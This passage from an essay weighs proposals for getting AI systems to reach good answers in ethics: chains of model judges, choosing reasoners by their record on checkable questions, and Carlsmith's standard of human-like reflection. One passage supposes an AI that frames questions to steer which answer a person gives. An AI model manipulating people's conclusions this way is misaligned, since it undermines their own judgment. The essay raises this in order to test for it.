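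The plan depends on judges being able to recognise philosophy better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they generally can, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good than to write philosophy that good. That is plausible, though Parfit's readers also have decades of other people's replies to help them.

Elasky and colleagues found some support for this outside philosophy. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the tasks judged 76% to 91% of the answers correctly. A judge that approved every answer would have been right about 60% to 74% of the time, so the improvement is real but not enormous, and it was measured on tasks with an answer key.

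Small biases could also build up over the generations. Suppose two essays are equally good, but one reaches a familiar conclusion and graders slightly prefer it. Say that each round of training multiplies the odds of getting the familiar essay instead of the other one by 1.1. After 10 rounds, the odds would be

$$1.1^{10}\approx 2.6$$

times as high, and after 50 rounds about 117 times. These numbers are made up, and better graders might notice the bias and correct it. But nobody could count on that, because the first human graders might share the bias and pass it on.

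Developers could have each generation of models grade the same set of human-rated arguments. If a later generation disagreed with the human ratings, the developers would have to find out why. This would catch a model that could no longer identify valid arguments, but it would provide little evidence of how well models grade arguments too hard for people to rate.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder might not lead to a single answer, because an ideal Kantian might be just as good a philosopher as an ideal utilitarian. That would matter less to someone looking only for defensible views than to someone who wanted the truth about ethics.

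The essay proposes running several ladders and trusting the conclusions they agree on. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the ladders had little in common. But today's models gave much the same answers on the worldview questionnaire, so ladders that began with them might agree because they started with nearly the same views.

### Choosing reasoners by their record

Carl Shulman's plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising, is for developers to build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simple theories, or they might differ in how they apply lessons from observation to questions that observation can't settle. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the best performers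 about ethics, which has no answer key.

The plan is attractive because a method of reasoning that often fails on checkable questions probably has faults, such as overconfidence or ignoring awkward evidence, that would also cause trouble in ethics. In the dataset of rated arguments, models that were better in general were usually better at judging philosophical arguments too, which gives some support to the idea that skill carries over. But extra reasoning, which helps a lot in mathematics and programming, did not reliably help models judge those arguments.

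The harder problem is that two methods could have equally good records and still lead to different conclusions about how to live. For example, the choice between the strict continuity view and the amended version that also counts present joy depends on how we weigh systematicity against faithfulness to ordinary judgments. Shulman's plan might seem to provide those weights, since physicists have had great success with simple theories.

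However, simple theories in physics earned that trust by predicting measurements before anyone made them, and no later measurement will show whether the child's day at the beach made her life better. A reasoner that learned from physics to prefer simplicity might choose the strict view for a reason that doesn't apply here.

Bentham's Bulldog raises the related doubt that, if morality depends on having the right intuitions to begin with, a reasoner with an excellent record in science could still lack them. The essay replies that superintelligent systems might be free of some common human biases, such as the failure to grasp very large numbers. Lacking that bias would help in comparing the suffering of a thousand people with that of a million, but it is less clear how it would help in deciding whether friendship matters more than achievement.

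Shulman's plan is therefore better at eliminating bad reasoners than at choosing among good ones. The plan would still be useful, because judges who can find false premises and invalid steps can reject many views before anyone has to rely on intuition. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

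### How close to human reflection

All of these schemes need a standard of good philosophy, and it isn't obvious that one standard suits every kind of mind. In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith argues that we should want AI to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but he speaks for himself in the essay.

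Carlsmith starts from the observation that people constantly have to apply their concepts to unfamiliar cases. Suppose someone who has thought mostly about how to treat other people has to decide whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be several reasonable ways to extend that person's principles, with no fact about which is correct. We may still care about extending our principles in our own way. Intelligent beings of any kind might agree about mathematics, but Carlsmith thinks that at least some of our philosophy, and ethics in particular, may be peculiar to humans. He adds that ethics never gets the kind of empirical feedback that would correct a mistake.

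Carlsmith doesn't think an AI's reflection has to match ours exactly. A system with a slightly different concept of honesty, extended in a slightly different way, could still be honest in the cases that matter. The match has to be much closer when a case is subtle and a mistake could do permanent damage. His main example is manipulation, because a highly capable AI will often have to decide what counts as manipulating people in situations they can't understand.

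A view that humans would never have thought of can still meet this standard. People can endorse an idea on reflection even if they could not have come up with it, just as they can accept a proof they would never have found. If someone reads about the continuity view, considers the objections, tries it for a while and still endorses it, the view meets the standard for that person. It may not do so for someone else, and Carlsmith accepts that different people might reflect in different ways.

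A view that people would reject even after careful reflection is harder to judge. If ethics has objective answers, such a view could be correct, and judges who insisted on human-like reflection would miss it. If ethics has no objective answers, it is unclear how the view would be better for people who could never accept it. A reader has no simple way to tell which is true, so a model's claim that humans are mistaken is not enough reason to adopt the view, though it may be enough reason to save the argument and reconsider it later.

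Using endorsement as a test also gives a persuasive model a lot of influence. Carlsmith imagines an AI that knows a person will give opposite answers to a question depending on how it presents the question. Whether people accept a new conception of the good could also depend on how it is presented. To check for this, researchers could have a supporter, an opponent and a neutral writer each explain the view to a separate group of readers. If most of the supporter's readers accept it and hardly any of the opponent's do, the readers are probably responding to the presentation more than to the view.

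How strict the judges should be also depends on what people will do with their verdict. Carlsmith points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time, and life usually goes on. Someone who tries the continuity view for a year can give it up. The decision might be much harder to reverse if a government had reorganised its schools around the view, or an AI system had applied it to millions of people.
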